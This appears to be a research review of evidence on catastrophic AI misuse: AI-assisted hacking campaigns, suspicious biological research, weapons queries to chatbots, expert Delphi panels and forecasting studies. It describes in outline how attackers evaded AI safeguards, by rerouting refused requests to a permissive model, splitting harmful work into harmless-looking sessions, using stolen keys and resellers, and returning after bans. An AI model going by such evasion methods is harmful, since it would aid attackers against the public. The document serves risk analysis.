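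Other details are also uncertain. Live Science attributes the breach to a small group, while Check Point and TechRadar report a single attacker. Nobody has publicly established who was responsible or why. ThaiCERT counted at least ten victims, but Gambit's fuller report in April gave nine. The 195 million stolen identities outnumber Mexico's population of roughly 130 million, so they cannot all belong to different living residents. Gambit had announced $61 million in funding a week before it published and stood to gain from the publicity. The Mexican authorities had reason to play down the breach, and their statements about its extent conflicted.

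The attack on a municipal water utility bears most directly on catastrophic risk, because an attacker who controlled a city's water supply could physically harm its residents. Dragos, an industrial security company, helped Gambit investigate the attack. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* reports that Claude did most of the technical work in the intrusion, which began in the utility's office network and led to an attempt to enter its operational technology, the systems that control physical equipment.

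Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity between December 2025 and August 2026, describes the operation against about fifty organisations. The operators were Chinese speakers, two of them undergraduates. They broke into only some of the organisations, and Anthropic describes three clear successes, against an education-technology company, a retailer and a government agency in Southeast Asia.

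In this operation, AI agents worked around the clock. A lead agent split the reconnaissance among many others working in parallel. Other agents looked for unknown flaws in security products, wrote code to exploit them and revised it until it worked on test copies. One of these workflows found more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month. The operators built the workflows, read the results and took part in some break-ins. Anthropic gives no percentage for the operators' share of the work, but says they focused their hands-on efforts exclusively on victims in China, so AI presumably did most of the work against targets outside China.

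None of these figures measures uplift, because nobody knows what the same people would have achieved without AI. The share of commands is a poor substitute, since the attacker in Mexico may have typed the few that mattered most. The size of the teams is better evidence. Anthropic thinks that campaigns like these would have needed many skilled operators even a year earlier, and it is hard to see how a few people could have done so much work at once without AI.

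### Suspicious biological research

Anthropic's September report also describes five cases of biological research that worried the company's investigators. Anthropic withheld the scientists' names, institutions and countries, and does not claim that any of them intended harm.

| Research | What Claude contributed | What the biological safety filter did |
|---|---|---|
| Altering chikungunya virus, including its ability to spread and evade immunity | Later editing of research materials | Blocked the original grant application |
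| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Data analysis, study design and editing | Confined the work to older, weaker models |
| Finding how poxviruses evade immunity | A complete grant application in about an hour | Did not block it |
| Cataloguing and optimising venom molecules | Help with the catalogue and the design software | Mostly did not intervene |
| Redesigning toxins by computer | Help with the research and progress reports | Mostly did not intervene |

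All five projects could have legitimate purposes. The poxvirus application aimed to weaken the virus by deleting a gene, and the venom project was looking for painkillers, but the same knowledge could help someone cause harm. Volz reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that the company could not tell whether the research was legitimate, yet calls the cases "potential plots", which is stronger than the evidence supports. The cases count as misuse only if the people involved intended harm or were reckless.

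Much of the suspicion comes from the scientists' use of resellers, anonymous accounts and American servers to conceal their access to Claude. But Anthropic does not offer its service in their countries, so a scientist there with peaceful aims would have to hide too. It is more suspicious that the chikungunya work was to take place at a military research institute, and that the researcher in the toxin case told Claude to keep descriptions of the substances vague. Even these details could have innocent explanations, since military laboratories also develop vaccines and scientists often guard unpublished work.

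Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions in states it considers adversarial and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The company says its cases are evidence of determined efforts to use Claude for sensitive research, not of an imminent attack.

The bird flu case is the most informative about uplift. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude and probably had access to virus samples. Anthropic judges that the models gave limited help, most of it clerical. But even limited help could matter to a trained scientist who already has a laboratory.

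In four of the five cases, Claude helped before Anthropic acted, though the headline of WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, an Associated Press story, could suggest that the safeguards stopped all this work. In the chikungunya case, the scientists used a platform whose operator regained access within days of being banned, and when Claude would refuse a request, the platform sent it to a more permissive model. David Stiefel, in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*, calls the risks manageable because companies and governments are investing in safeguards. That seems too confident when a banned user can return so quickly. His advice not to dismiss the findings or overreact to them is sounder.

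### Questions about weapons

In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons and biological weapons. Its sources included current and former employees of AI companies. Most of the questions concerned poisons, according to *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026). Experts later reviewed the conversations and judged some of the answers "deadly accurate". OpenAI banned the users but did not notify the authorities, and American federal law did not require it to. The company said it refers users to the police when it finds a credible real-world danger.

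Some people asked chatbots how to spread pathogens through the air, and one wanted to make measles resistant to the vaccine, according to Antena 3's *WSJ*, a Romanian summary of the story. Another asked about ricin, a highly toxic poison, and then spoke of killing their parents. That remark is evidence of intent, though people also say such things without meaning them. The intent behind most of the questions is unknown. People familiar with the exchanges could not tell whether users wanted weapons or were testing the chatbots, according to Mediafax's *WSJ*, another Romanian summary.

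A few hundred people is on the order of one in a million ChatGPT users. This suggests that the interest is rare, but it is less reassuring about the danger, because one competent attacker is enough to cause an epidemic. The count also leaves out anyone who went unnoticed. It is also unclear how much the chatbot's answers add to the risk. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* treats as an open question whether chatbots create new dangers or make existing information easier to find.

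Pearl gives the example of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, whose members reportedly asked a chatbot how to modify motorcycles for jumping and then used the bikes in a successful attack. If the report is true, this was real misuse, but Pearl thinks a good book on the subject would probably have helped them as much.

Police sometimes find stronger evidence of intent than AI companies can. In 2025 the Indian authorities arrested a doctor who they say was planning to attack crowded places with a toxin made from beans. Inc. reports that officials recovered evidence from his ChatGPT history, but that does not show how much ChatGPT helped him.

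### Weapons and surveillance

Intent is clearer in cases where people used AI to develop weapons. Anthropic's September report describes a group in northern Yemen that used Claude Code instead of software engineers to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The group assigned separate copies of Claude to write code, do research and review the results. It test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and asked Claude within hours what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon. In another case, Russian freelancers developed software for a drone swarm that could select people as targets and detonate without a human decision. They tested it in simulation and loaded parts of it onto real circuit boards.

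An operator linked to Iran used Claude to design parts of a domestic surveillance platform that combined number-plate recognition with interception of mobile phone signals. The report also describes nine influence operations. These cases are early steps towards AI-assisted repression and manipulation, although none approached a global scale.

### What the record misses

Providers can report only the misuse they detect, and attackers hide it in several ways. Some use stolen access keys, so their activity appears to come from the keys' owners. Others use services that do not retain conversations, or divide a harmful project into tasks that look harmless. Claude refused nine of ten openly malicious requests from one Iranian user, but the safeguards worked less consistently when the user spread the work over smaller sessions.

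Open-weight models are even harder to monitor, because a person who runs one privately sends nothing to its developer. *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, warns that skilled attackers may choose such models for this reason, so Anthropic's data probably understate what they do. Some direct evidence of this comes from a Chinese defence researcher who used Claude to build radar-jamming software and ran a private model alongside it.

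Published cases can also overstate the danger, because companies choose unusual ones to publish. Anthropic says the cases in its September report are not typical. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and in the report it recommends identity checks and special access for trusted users, which it has a commercial interest in providing. But it also admits that banned users returned and that Claude helped people it should not have helped. Those admissions are more credible than its praise for its own safeguards, because they can damage its reputation.

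Anthropic found no cases of malicious hacking with its most capable models, Fable and Mythos. The models' stronger safeguards may have prevented it, but attackers may also have preferred models with weaker safeguards or avoided detection.

### How far the absence of a catastrophe is reassuring

The lack of a mass-casualty attack attributed to AI is good evidence that such attacks are not yet easy and common. It is poor evidence about whether they are merely rare or extremely rare. Suppose someone is undecided between an alarming view, on which current AI makes the yearly chance of such an attack 5 per cent, and a calmer view, on which it is 0.1 per cent. A quiet year is likely on both views, with a probability of 95 per cent on the alarming one and 99.9 per cent on the calmer one. Someone who started at 50 per cent for each should therefore still give the alarming view

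0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.999) = 48.7 per cent.

Even four such years would lower it only to 45 per cent, and years with weaker models provide less evidence. Anthropic says that its 2025 models were well below the level needed to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, but that it can no longer give the same assurance. An attacker who began with a 2026 model might also need months or years to prepare, so a project could already be under way without leaving any public trace.

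Failed and minor attacks are more informative, because they should be much more common than successful catastrophes. If AI had put biological weapons within reach of many people who wanted them, police would probably be finding secret laboratories and hospitals would be treating people who had accidentally poisoned themselves. There appears to be little public evidence of this kind beyond the Indian arrest. This lack of evidence is a better reason to think that few novices can yet use AI to make such weapons, but it is less reassuring about states and skilled groups, which can hide their failures.

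The lack of deaths from AI-assisted hacking so far may be partly due to what attackers have wanted. The people behind the largest documented campaigns mostly wanted data, and a thief or spy usually gains by keeping the victim's systems running. A government at war might want to shut them down, and the attempt on the Mexican water utility suggests that an attacker can use AI to pursue control systems as well as records.

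AI's part in an attack could also go unrecorded. Investigators might never recover the attacker's conversations with a chatbot, and would have little chance of doing so if the model ran on a private computer. They might not even realise that an attack had happened. Anthropic points out that a deliberate release of chikungunya would be hard to tell from a natural outbreak, since the virus already circulates.

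## Expert panels that rank the risks

Because no AI-enabled catastrophe has happened, some researchers ask specialists to judge how likely one is. In the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, 272 experts assessed 24 risks in late 2025. Those who rated weapons and cyberattacks put the chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 at 21 per cent on average. This is good evidence that many people who work on AI risk are seriously worried, but only a rough guide to how likely a catastrophe is.

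### How a Delphi study works

When experts meet as a committee, senior or forceful members can dominate, and people often defend a position because they have already taken it in public. The Delphi method lets experts exchange arguments without meeting. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) is an early account of the method from the RAND Corporation.

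The organisers choose a panel and send each member the same questions. The experts answer separately, usually with reasons. The organisers then send back a summary of the answers without names, and each expert can revise their answers before the next round. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version with four questionnaires, in which the organisers asked anyone whose answer fell outside the interquartile range, the span containing the middle half of the answers, to defend or reconsider it.

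Anonymity lets a junior researcher contradict a famous professor, and lets the professor change their mind without embarrassment. Feedback can show experts that they misread a question or missed an argument. In the 2025 rounds, for example, one expert revised their scores for the AI race after other people's comments persuaded them that severe harm could begin with companies neglecting safety.

Opinions usually converge over successive rounds, as *Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) reported. But people may move towards the group because they have learned something or simply because they have seen what the majority thinks. *Delphi Assessment* (Sackman, 1974) called the conventional Delphi method unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and called for more rigorous questionnaires in its place. This criticism is especially relevant to catastrophes, because there are no past cases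 against which to check the panel's answers. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026), a methods guide, concludes that a Delphi study supports a claim about expert consensus "and nothing stronger".

*The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025) criticises studies of this kind for defining consensus inconsistently. Saeri and colleagues required at least 90 per cent of ratings to fall within one point of the median. Their methods section also requires more than 60 per cent to match the median exactly, but their supplement puts that figure at 50 per cent. They applied this test only to ratings of vulnerability and responsibility. They set no consensus test for the probabilities of catastrophe, so the 21 per cent is an average rather than a number the experts agreed on.

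### The panel and its questions

To qualify, experts needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. The researchers invited some people directly and others after colleagues nominated them. Of the 826 people invited, 163 took part. Other participants joined through a public sign-up form or professional networks. Panel members came from 37 countries, but 79 per cent were from Europe or North America. Among those with a recorded employer, 45 per cent worked at universities and 4 per cent at leading AI companies.

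The rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three. Between rounds, they saw charts of the group's ratings, other experts' comments and AI-written summaries of those comments. Their earlier answers were already filled in, which saved time but may also have encouraged people to keep them.

The 24 risks came from the MIT AI Risk Repository. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over five years, so 20 points on the top level meant a 20 per cent chance of catastrophic harm. The levels covered ten kinds of harm, three of which appear below.

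| Level | Deaths and injuries | Financial loss | Harm to democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | None, or minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None, or slight irregularities |
| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference and widespread misinformation |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
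| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse or lasting authoritarian rule |

Experts answered for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", companies and governments continue what they already do but add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

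### Results for misuse

Three of the 24 categories bear most directly on catastrophic misuse. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people using AI to write malware, develop weapons or cause mass harm. "Dangerous capabilities" covers AI abilities such as weapons design and hacking, and is not limited to misuse. "Power centralisation" covers the concentration of power and wealth among those who control powerful AI.

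| Risk | Experts rating it | Catastrophic harm by 2030, business as usual | 95% interval | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 16.9 to 26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% | 15.1 to 27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 18.0% | 12.1 to 24.8% | 11% |

The intervals overlap so much that the order of the three means little. On overall severity, averaged across the five levels, the three scored 3.49, 3.49 and 3.47 out of 5. Saeri and colleagues calculated the intervals by bootstrapping, or repeatedly drawing random samples from the panel's answers and averaging each sample. The intervals therefore indicate how much the average might change with a different set of similar experts, but they would be just as narrow if all such experts shared the same mistake.

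The experts' estimates were roughly two-fifths lower with pragmatic mitigations, but it is unclear what mitigations they had in mind. For cyberattacks, one expert imagined attackers and defenders both having powerful AI and reaching a rough balance. For dangerous capabilities, another imagined a far more ambitious programme of controls on computing power, compulsory testing before release and mandatory incident reporting. Saeri and colleagues reply that they deliberately kept the description short, because a specific budget might have anchored people to a number they could not interpret, and a detailed policy package would have built in assumptions that experts might reject. Those reasons are fair, but with so short a description, the fall from 21 to 12 per cent cannot be used to estimate what any particular policy would achieve.

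The scale may also explain some of the fall, because a risk that starts high has more room to drop. The researchers could not distinguish this effect from a belief that the larger risks are easier to reduce.

The experts also gave their answers a year ago, before AI agents broke into Hugging Face and before the 2026 models solved hacking challenges that almost every human participant had failed. Both events would probably have raised some experts' estimates for cyberattacks, though a panel might also give more weight to the stronger safeguards companies have since introduced.

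### Several routes to the same threshold

The catastrophic level covers deaths, financial losses and intangible harm, so the average does not show how many experts had deaths in mind. The 21 per cent is therefore not an estimate of the chance of a million deaths.

The experts' written comments suggest that some were adding up losses from ordinary crime rather than picturing a single event. One argued that cyberattacks involving AI already cost more than 20 billion dollars a year, which the expert treated as the catastrophic level, apparently by spreading the 100 billion threshold over five years. The expert's count also included losses that criminals would have caused without AI, so it did not measure the marginal risk. Anyone who applied this view consistently would put the probability close to 100 per cent. Most of the panel evidently read the question differently, but even a few such answers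 could have raised the average noticeably.

Saeri and colleagues had anticipated part of this problem. In a pilot test with six experts, they found that their original financial threshold for "catastrophic", 10 billion dollars, was too low because some risks already caused more damage than that every year, so they raised it to 100 billion. The change left a gap between "severe" and "catastrophic", where a cyberattack that cost 50 billion dollars, five times as much as NotPetya, would fall. They judged that a sixth level would have made the survey more tiring without making it much more precise.

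The 18 per cent figure for power centralisation is even harder to interpret, and it is not an estimate of the chance of an AI-enabled coup. A coup that ended democracy in one country would count only as severe, because the top level requires global collapse or lasting authoritarian rule. The category also includes an unfair distribution of AI's benefits, which may involve no misuse. One expert supported their severity rating by pointing out that ten companies, most of them now AI companies, made up 38 per cent of the value of the S&P 500 index of American shares.

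### How a few high answers move the average

The published percentages are means, which can be much higher than the typical answer. The median is the middle answer when all of them are put in order, so it hardly responds to a few extreme ones. Suppose that 63 of the 84 experts on weapons and cyberattacks had answered 5 per cent and the other 21 had answered 69 per cent. The mean would be

(63 × 5 + 21 × 69) / 84 = 21 per cent,

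but the median would be only 5 per cent.

These numbers are invented, but the real answers may have been almost as spread out. A 95 per cent interval for a mean is normally about 3.92 standard errors wide, and the standard error is the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, divided by the square root of the number of answers. For weapons and cyberattacks, this gives

standard deviation ≈ √84 × (27.5 − 15.1) / 3.92 ≈ 29 percentage points.

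The invented panel has a standard deviation of about 28. Since nobody can answer below zero, a spread of 29 points around a mean of 21 almost certainly means that many experts gave low figures and a minority gave very high ones. This agrees with the researchers' statement that disagreement about severity was greatest over the chance of catastrophe. Anyone can check the exact distribution in the public data.

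A government that trusted all the experts equally should still use the mean as its probability. The median would be the same whether a worried quarter of the panel answered 69 per cent or 99. But a government that read the 21 per cent mean as a shared view would miss the most important information, that the specialists still disagreed widely after reading one another's arguments for three months.

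### Why the 24 probabilities cannot be added

The experts put 18 of the risks at 10 per cent or more. Adding those figures would give at least 180 per cent, which is impossible for a probability, because the sum counts overlapping cases more than once. The chance of at least one catastrophe across the three categories in the results table depends on how much they overlap.

| Assumption | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
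|---|---|
| The smaller risks occur only when the largest one does | 21.5% |
| The three risks are independent | 1 − 0.785 × 0.79 × 0.82 = 49% |
| No two of them ever occur together | 60.5% |

The panel's beliefs could imply a combined probability anywhere from the first figure to the last. Saeri and colleagues did not ask about joint probabilities, but they expect catastrophes to be correlated, which makes the lower part of the range more plausible. A different group rated each risk, so even a correct formula would combine the views of different people.

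Other categories describe causes of catastrophe more than catastrophes themselves. One expert gave a 40 per cent probability to catastrophic harm from governance failure, partly because weak rules could let states secretly develop autonomous weapons. Harm from those weapons would also count under the category for weapons and cyberattacks. The researchers wanted categories that people could tell apart, and splitting them further would have lengthened a survey that already asked each expert for many ratings.

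### Who counts as an expert

Experts chose the risks they felt qualified to judge, and most chose many. Adding up the number of raters for each risk gives 2,296, an average of more than eight risks per person, which casts some doubt on how specialised the judgements were. The "weapons and cyberattacks" category is also very broad. It includes malware, drones, and nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. A malware specialist may know little about growing viruses, but would still have had to give one answer for the whole category.

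People who choose to study a danger, and then agree to a long survey about it, may also be more worried than their colleagues. Nearly everyone on the panel had worked on AI risk for at least two years. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, asked participants whether people generally overstate the catastrophic risks of advanced AI, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). AI safety researchers averaged 1.57, while academics and engineers both averaged above 3. A Delphi panel made up mainly of academics and engineers would probably have given lower probabilities, although the 2025 Delphi panel also included people from AI ethics, policy and corporate risk management.

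Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their experts may have been unusually concerned, particularly about their own fields. They also acknowledge that, in research on long-range forecasting, specialists have often given extreme outcomes higher probabilities than practised forecasters have. They chose specialists because they doubted that generalists knew enough to distinguish 24 technical risks. That reason supports trusting the panel's comparisons between risks better than it supports trusting its percentages.

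The study partly corrects for experts rating their own fields by letting every expert name the three risks that worried them most from all 24. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, though chosen by only 26.8 per cent of the panel, followed by power centralisation with 23.5 per cent and disinformation and influence with 22.1 per cent. If people had picked three risks at random, each would have received 12.5 per cent. The high position of the first two therefore does not depend only on the people who specialise in them.

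An older and larger survey suggests that concern about misuse extends beyond risk specialists. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), 1,345 AI researchers rated how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. Seventy-three per cent chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern for AI that lets dangerous groups make powerful tools such as engineered viruses. The same share chose these ratings for authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations, and 79 per cent did for the manipulation of public opinion.

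These answers cannot confirm the Delphi percentages. A researcher might call a scenario concerning because it is likely or because it would be terrible, and the survey did not separate the two. The survey also predates the models that changed what AI can contribute to an attack. But it still suggests that worries about misuse are shared beyond the people who chose to study AI risk.

### Who can act and who gets hurt

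The Delphi panel also rated how vulnerable seven groups were to each risk and how responsible they were for addressing it. Vulnerability combined a group's exposure to AI with how badly it would suffer if something went wrong. Responsibility combined a group's duty to act, its ability to act and its part in causing the harm. Saeri and colleagues found a wide gap between the people most at risk and the organisations best placed to protect them.

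| Group | Typical vulnerability (out of 5) | Typical responsibility (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public and others affected by AI | 4 to 5 | 2 to 3 |
| Developers of general-purpose AI | 3 to 4 | 4 to 5 |

The panel also gave governments, regulators and standards bodies 4 to 5 for responsibility. It rated companies that supply computing power and data among the least vulnerable groups overall, though weapons and cyberattacks were one of the exceptions. Among industries, it considered national security extremely vulnerable to weapons and cyberattacks and to dangerous capabilities.

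The same gap exists in aviation, medicine and nuclear power, where passengers, patients and neighbours depend on engineers and regulators. Those industries have compulsory standards, inspections and legal liability to make the people responsible take care. The researchers argue that AI has few equivalents, and that a developer who delays a model to make it safer bears the whole burden of the delay while everyone shares the benefit. Voluntary restraint is therefore likely to be insufficient, even if every developer understands the danger.

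Not all the experts agreed that developers should bear so much of the responsibility. One, commenting on discrimination by AI, compared general-purpose AI to a knife. If the law blamed manufacturers more than criminals for stabbings, the expert argued, manufacturers would sell only blunt knives and criminals would switch to clubs. The comparison has some force for small crimes, which the police can investigate and the courts can punish. It is much weaker for an engineered epidemic, because punishing the attacker would not stop the disease, and an attacker willing to die would not fear punishment. A developer's refusal to help could prevent the harm if no equally capable model was available elsewhere.

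The study's list of groups also fits misuse poorly because it has no separate category for attackers. A terrorist who uses a chatbot counts as an "AI user", as do the office workers and students whom the panel considered highly vulnerable. One expert rated users minimally responsible for weapons and cyberattacks because they do not control how AI systems are built or repaired, which makes sense for ordinary customers but not for attackers.

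MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary for general readers, presents stronger controls, enforceable rules and international coordination as implications the experts point to. The survey did not ask which measures would work or what they would cost, so these are mainly the researchers' own inferences. The researchers also argue, citing American guidelines for dams, that many risk-management frameworks would treat a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe in five years as intolerable. But engineers can inspect a dam and study earlier failures, while the Delphi percentages average widely differing opinions. The case for rules is stronger if it rests on developers' incentives, which would be a problem even if the true probability were far below 10 per cent.

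## Probability forecasts and how accurate they have been

Nobody can check the Delphi panel's probabilities until late 2030. Forecasting researchers partly get around this delay by also asking about nearer events, such as AI's score on a test or the result of an experiment, and comparing the forecasts with the outcomes. In biology, forecasters have both underestimated and overestimated AI. They thought it would not match a team of expert virologists on a written test until after 2030, but it did so in 2025. They also expected AI to help novices in a laboratory far more than it did.

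### Conditional forecasts

A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event assuming that another has occurred. To estimate the chance of an epidemic in 2028, a forecaster has to guess how capable AI will be by then, what attackers will do with it and how governments will respond. If the question instead assumes that AI has reached a certain level of capability, people who disagree about the speed of progress can still compare their views of the danger.

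Let *E* be the epidemic and *C* the condition. The overall forecast is an average of two conditional forecasts, weighted by how likely the condition is:

P(*E*) = P(*E* | *C*) × P(*C*) + P(*E* | not *C*) × (1 − P(*C*)).

The last term cannot be negative, so P(*C*) is at most P(*E*) / P(*E* | *C*). Someone who gives the epidemic a 0.3 per cent chance overall, but a 1.5 per cent chance if the condition holds, cannot consistently give the condition more than a 20 per cent chance. If they then learn that the condition holds, and nothing else relevant, their overall forecast should rise to 1.5 per cent.

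A conditional forecast, such as the chance of an attack if a policy is adopted, may not measure the policy's effect. Governments might start checking orders for genetic material because somebody had just attempted an attack. Years with checks could then be more dangerous than years without them, even if the checks reduced the risk. Forecasters' answers may also depend on whether they imagine the policy added to the world as it is or imagine the events that would lead a government to adopt it.

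### Combining and scoring the answers

Estimates of rare events can differ by a factor of hundreds, and a few high answers can pull the mean far above the median, as they probably did in the Delphi study. Logarithmic pooling, which averages the logarithms of the probabilities and rescales the result, reduces this effect. If five people answer 0.01, 0.1, 0.3, 1 and 10 per cent, the pooled estimate is about 0.32 per cent, while the mean is about 2.3 per cent. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) recommends this method for experts who have studied the same evidence, since their estimates are not independent.

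Once the outcome is known, researchers can score each forecast. The Brier score is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, so a perfect forecast scores 0 and worse forecasts score lower.

In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters (generalists with unusually accurate records) gave this a 2.3 per cent chance when asked in 2022, and domain experts gave it 8.6 per cent. Their Brier scores would be 0.95 and 0.84, and their logarithmic scores −3.8 and −2.5. A forecast of 50 per cent would have scored 0.25 and −0.7, far better than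 either group's scores.

### The 2025 study of epidemic risk

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, used conditional forecasts to study how AI might change the risk of a human-caused epidemic. They surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters for the Forecasting Research Institute. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 27 reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory work.

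Participants estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then estimated it again for each of 13 hypothetical AI abilities, supposing that a test in early 2026 had shown AI to have that ability. The median expert put the chance at 0.3 per cent at first, and at 1.5 per cent if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, the set of troubleshooting questions that Zhang and colleagues later gave to novices. The superforecasters' results were similar.

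The experts also considered what safeguards could do if AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus. Without new safeguards, their median forecast was 1.25 per cent. With two safeguards in place it fell to 0.4 per cent, which removes about nine-tenths of the increase over the starting figure. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes the two measures:

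- Developers of the most advanced models would have to keep the parameters private and protect the models against jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round a model's refusals.
- Major economies would require companies that make genetic material to check their customers and orders.

The 0.4 per cent figure assumes rules that governments have not fully adopted. Developers still publish the parameters of capable models, and checks on orders remain voluntary under American federal law. It also depends on the experts' judgement of how well the measures would work against people trying to evade them, which nobody has tested at that scale.

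The forecasts of AI progress soon proved wrong. The median participant thought AI would not match the top virologists until after 2030. The researchers, working with SecureBio, found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey and at least five years earlier than the median forecast.

The experts' forecast may not have risen to 1.5 per cent, even though the condition for it has been met. After August 2025, the same institute surveyed 77 forecasters about a similar outbreak in 2028, and the median answer was still 0.3 per cent. The two panels differed, and some of the 77 may not have known about o3's result. Forecasters may also see a high test score as a sign of great danger while it is hypothetical, but worry less once a model has achieved it and no disaster has followed.

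### Forecasting the laboratory trial

The later survey was mainly about Active Site's trial of novices in a biology laboratory. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict how many participants in each of the trial's groups would complete the three central tasks. The table compares their median predictions with the results.

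| Group | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Biosecurity experts | Between 8% and 30% | Between 16% and 40% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists made the least accurate forecasts, although they knew the most about the work. Much of their error came from overestimating how well novices would do without AI. They expected 30 per cent to succeed with the internet alone, perhaps because people who do a procedure every week forget how hard it was to learn.

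None of the differences between the groups was statistically significant, so they could be partly due to chance, although the groups kept the same order in more than 75 per cent of repeated random samples of the answers. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a paper based on a workshop, describes superforecasters as a partial substitute where specialists are scarce. The superforecasters' better results give some support to that idea, but they come from only one trial.

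The forecasters appear to have overestimated AI's effect in percentage points, but not necessarily as a ratio. Their median forecasts imply that AI would raise the success rate by 15 percentage points, well above the maximum of about 6 that is consistent with the trial's results. They also imply that AI would multiply the success rate by 2.25, which Hong and colleagues could not rule out.

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters learned the trial's results and reconsidered the chance of an outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or cause a trillion dollars in damage. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. Among the 15 people whose predictions about the trial had been most accurate, it fell from 0.18 to 0.10 per cent.

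A small revision is reasonable, because the trial did not test state programmes or trained groups, which could also start an outbreak. Parry and colleagues also counted accidental releases as human-caused, so the original 0.3 per cent forecast covered accidents as well as misuse.

The forecasters would have changed their forecasts more in response to a different result. Their median forecast of an outbreak would be 0.7 per cent if a repeat of the trial in 2026 found that 25 per cent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 per cent without it, and 1.3 per cent if half succeeded with AI. They thought, then, that making novices five times as successful would roughly double the risk of an outbreak.

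The forecasters did not expect such a result. Their median prediction for the AI group was 7 per cent in 2026 and 11 per cent in 2030, and the middle half of the answers for 2026 ranged from 6 to 7.5 per cent. These figures are so close to the 2025 results that many forecasters seem to have assumed new models would perform much as the older ones had in that trial. The same assumption about hacking would have proved wrong within months, when AI agents solved challenges that nearly everyone in RAND's trial had failed.

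Forecasters have therefore underestimated AI's progress on tests and overestimated how much the AI of 2025 would help people do practical work. These errors affect a forecast of catastrophe in opposite directions, but there is no reason to think they cancel out. Forecasters who correct only the first error, because AI overtook the experts years earlier than forecast, will tend to overstate what novices can do, while those who correct only the second might assume that the poor laboratory results will last.

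### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The same institute ran its largest test of forecasters, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, between June and October 2022, before ChatGPT was released. In it, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts made forecasts about threats from AI, nuclear war, disease and climate change. They first worked alone and gave written reasons for their forecasts. They then joined teams, debated their differences and set out the strongest arguments for high estimates, low estimates and their team's median.

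The organisers kept the questions about catastrophic and extinction-level pathogens out of these debates because written arguments might have given an attacker ideas. Participants answered them in separate surveys before and after the tournament. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk* that the median superforecaster gave a 0.8 per cent chance of an engineered pathogen killing at least a tenth of humanity, compared with 3 per cent for the median biological risk expert. For extinction, the figures were 0.01 per cent and 1 per cent. Only seven biological risk experts completed the final survey, so a few more respondents could easily have changed their medians.

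The experts' answers are also hard to reconcile with one another. They were more worried than the superforecasters about engineered pathogens in general, yet their median forecast for biological weapons attacks killing more than 100,000 people by 2050 was zero. The superforecasters expected 0.15 such attacks by states and 0.038 by other groups. Williams suggests that people may not have connected their overall estimates to particular routes, or that the experts had other routes in mind, such as an AI system that releases a pathogen itself.

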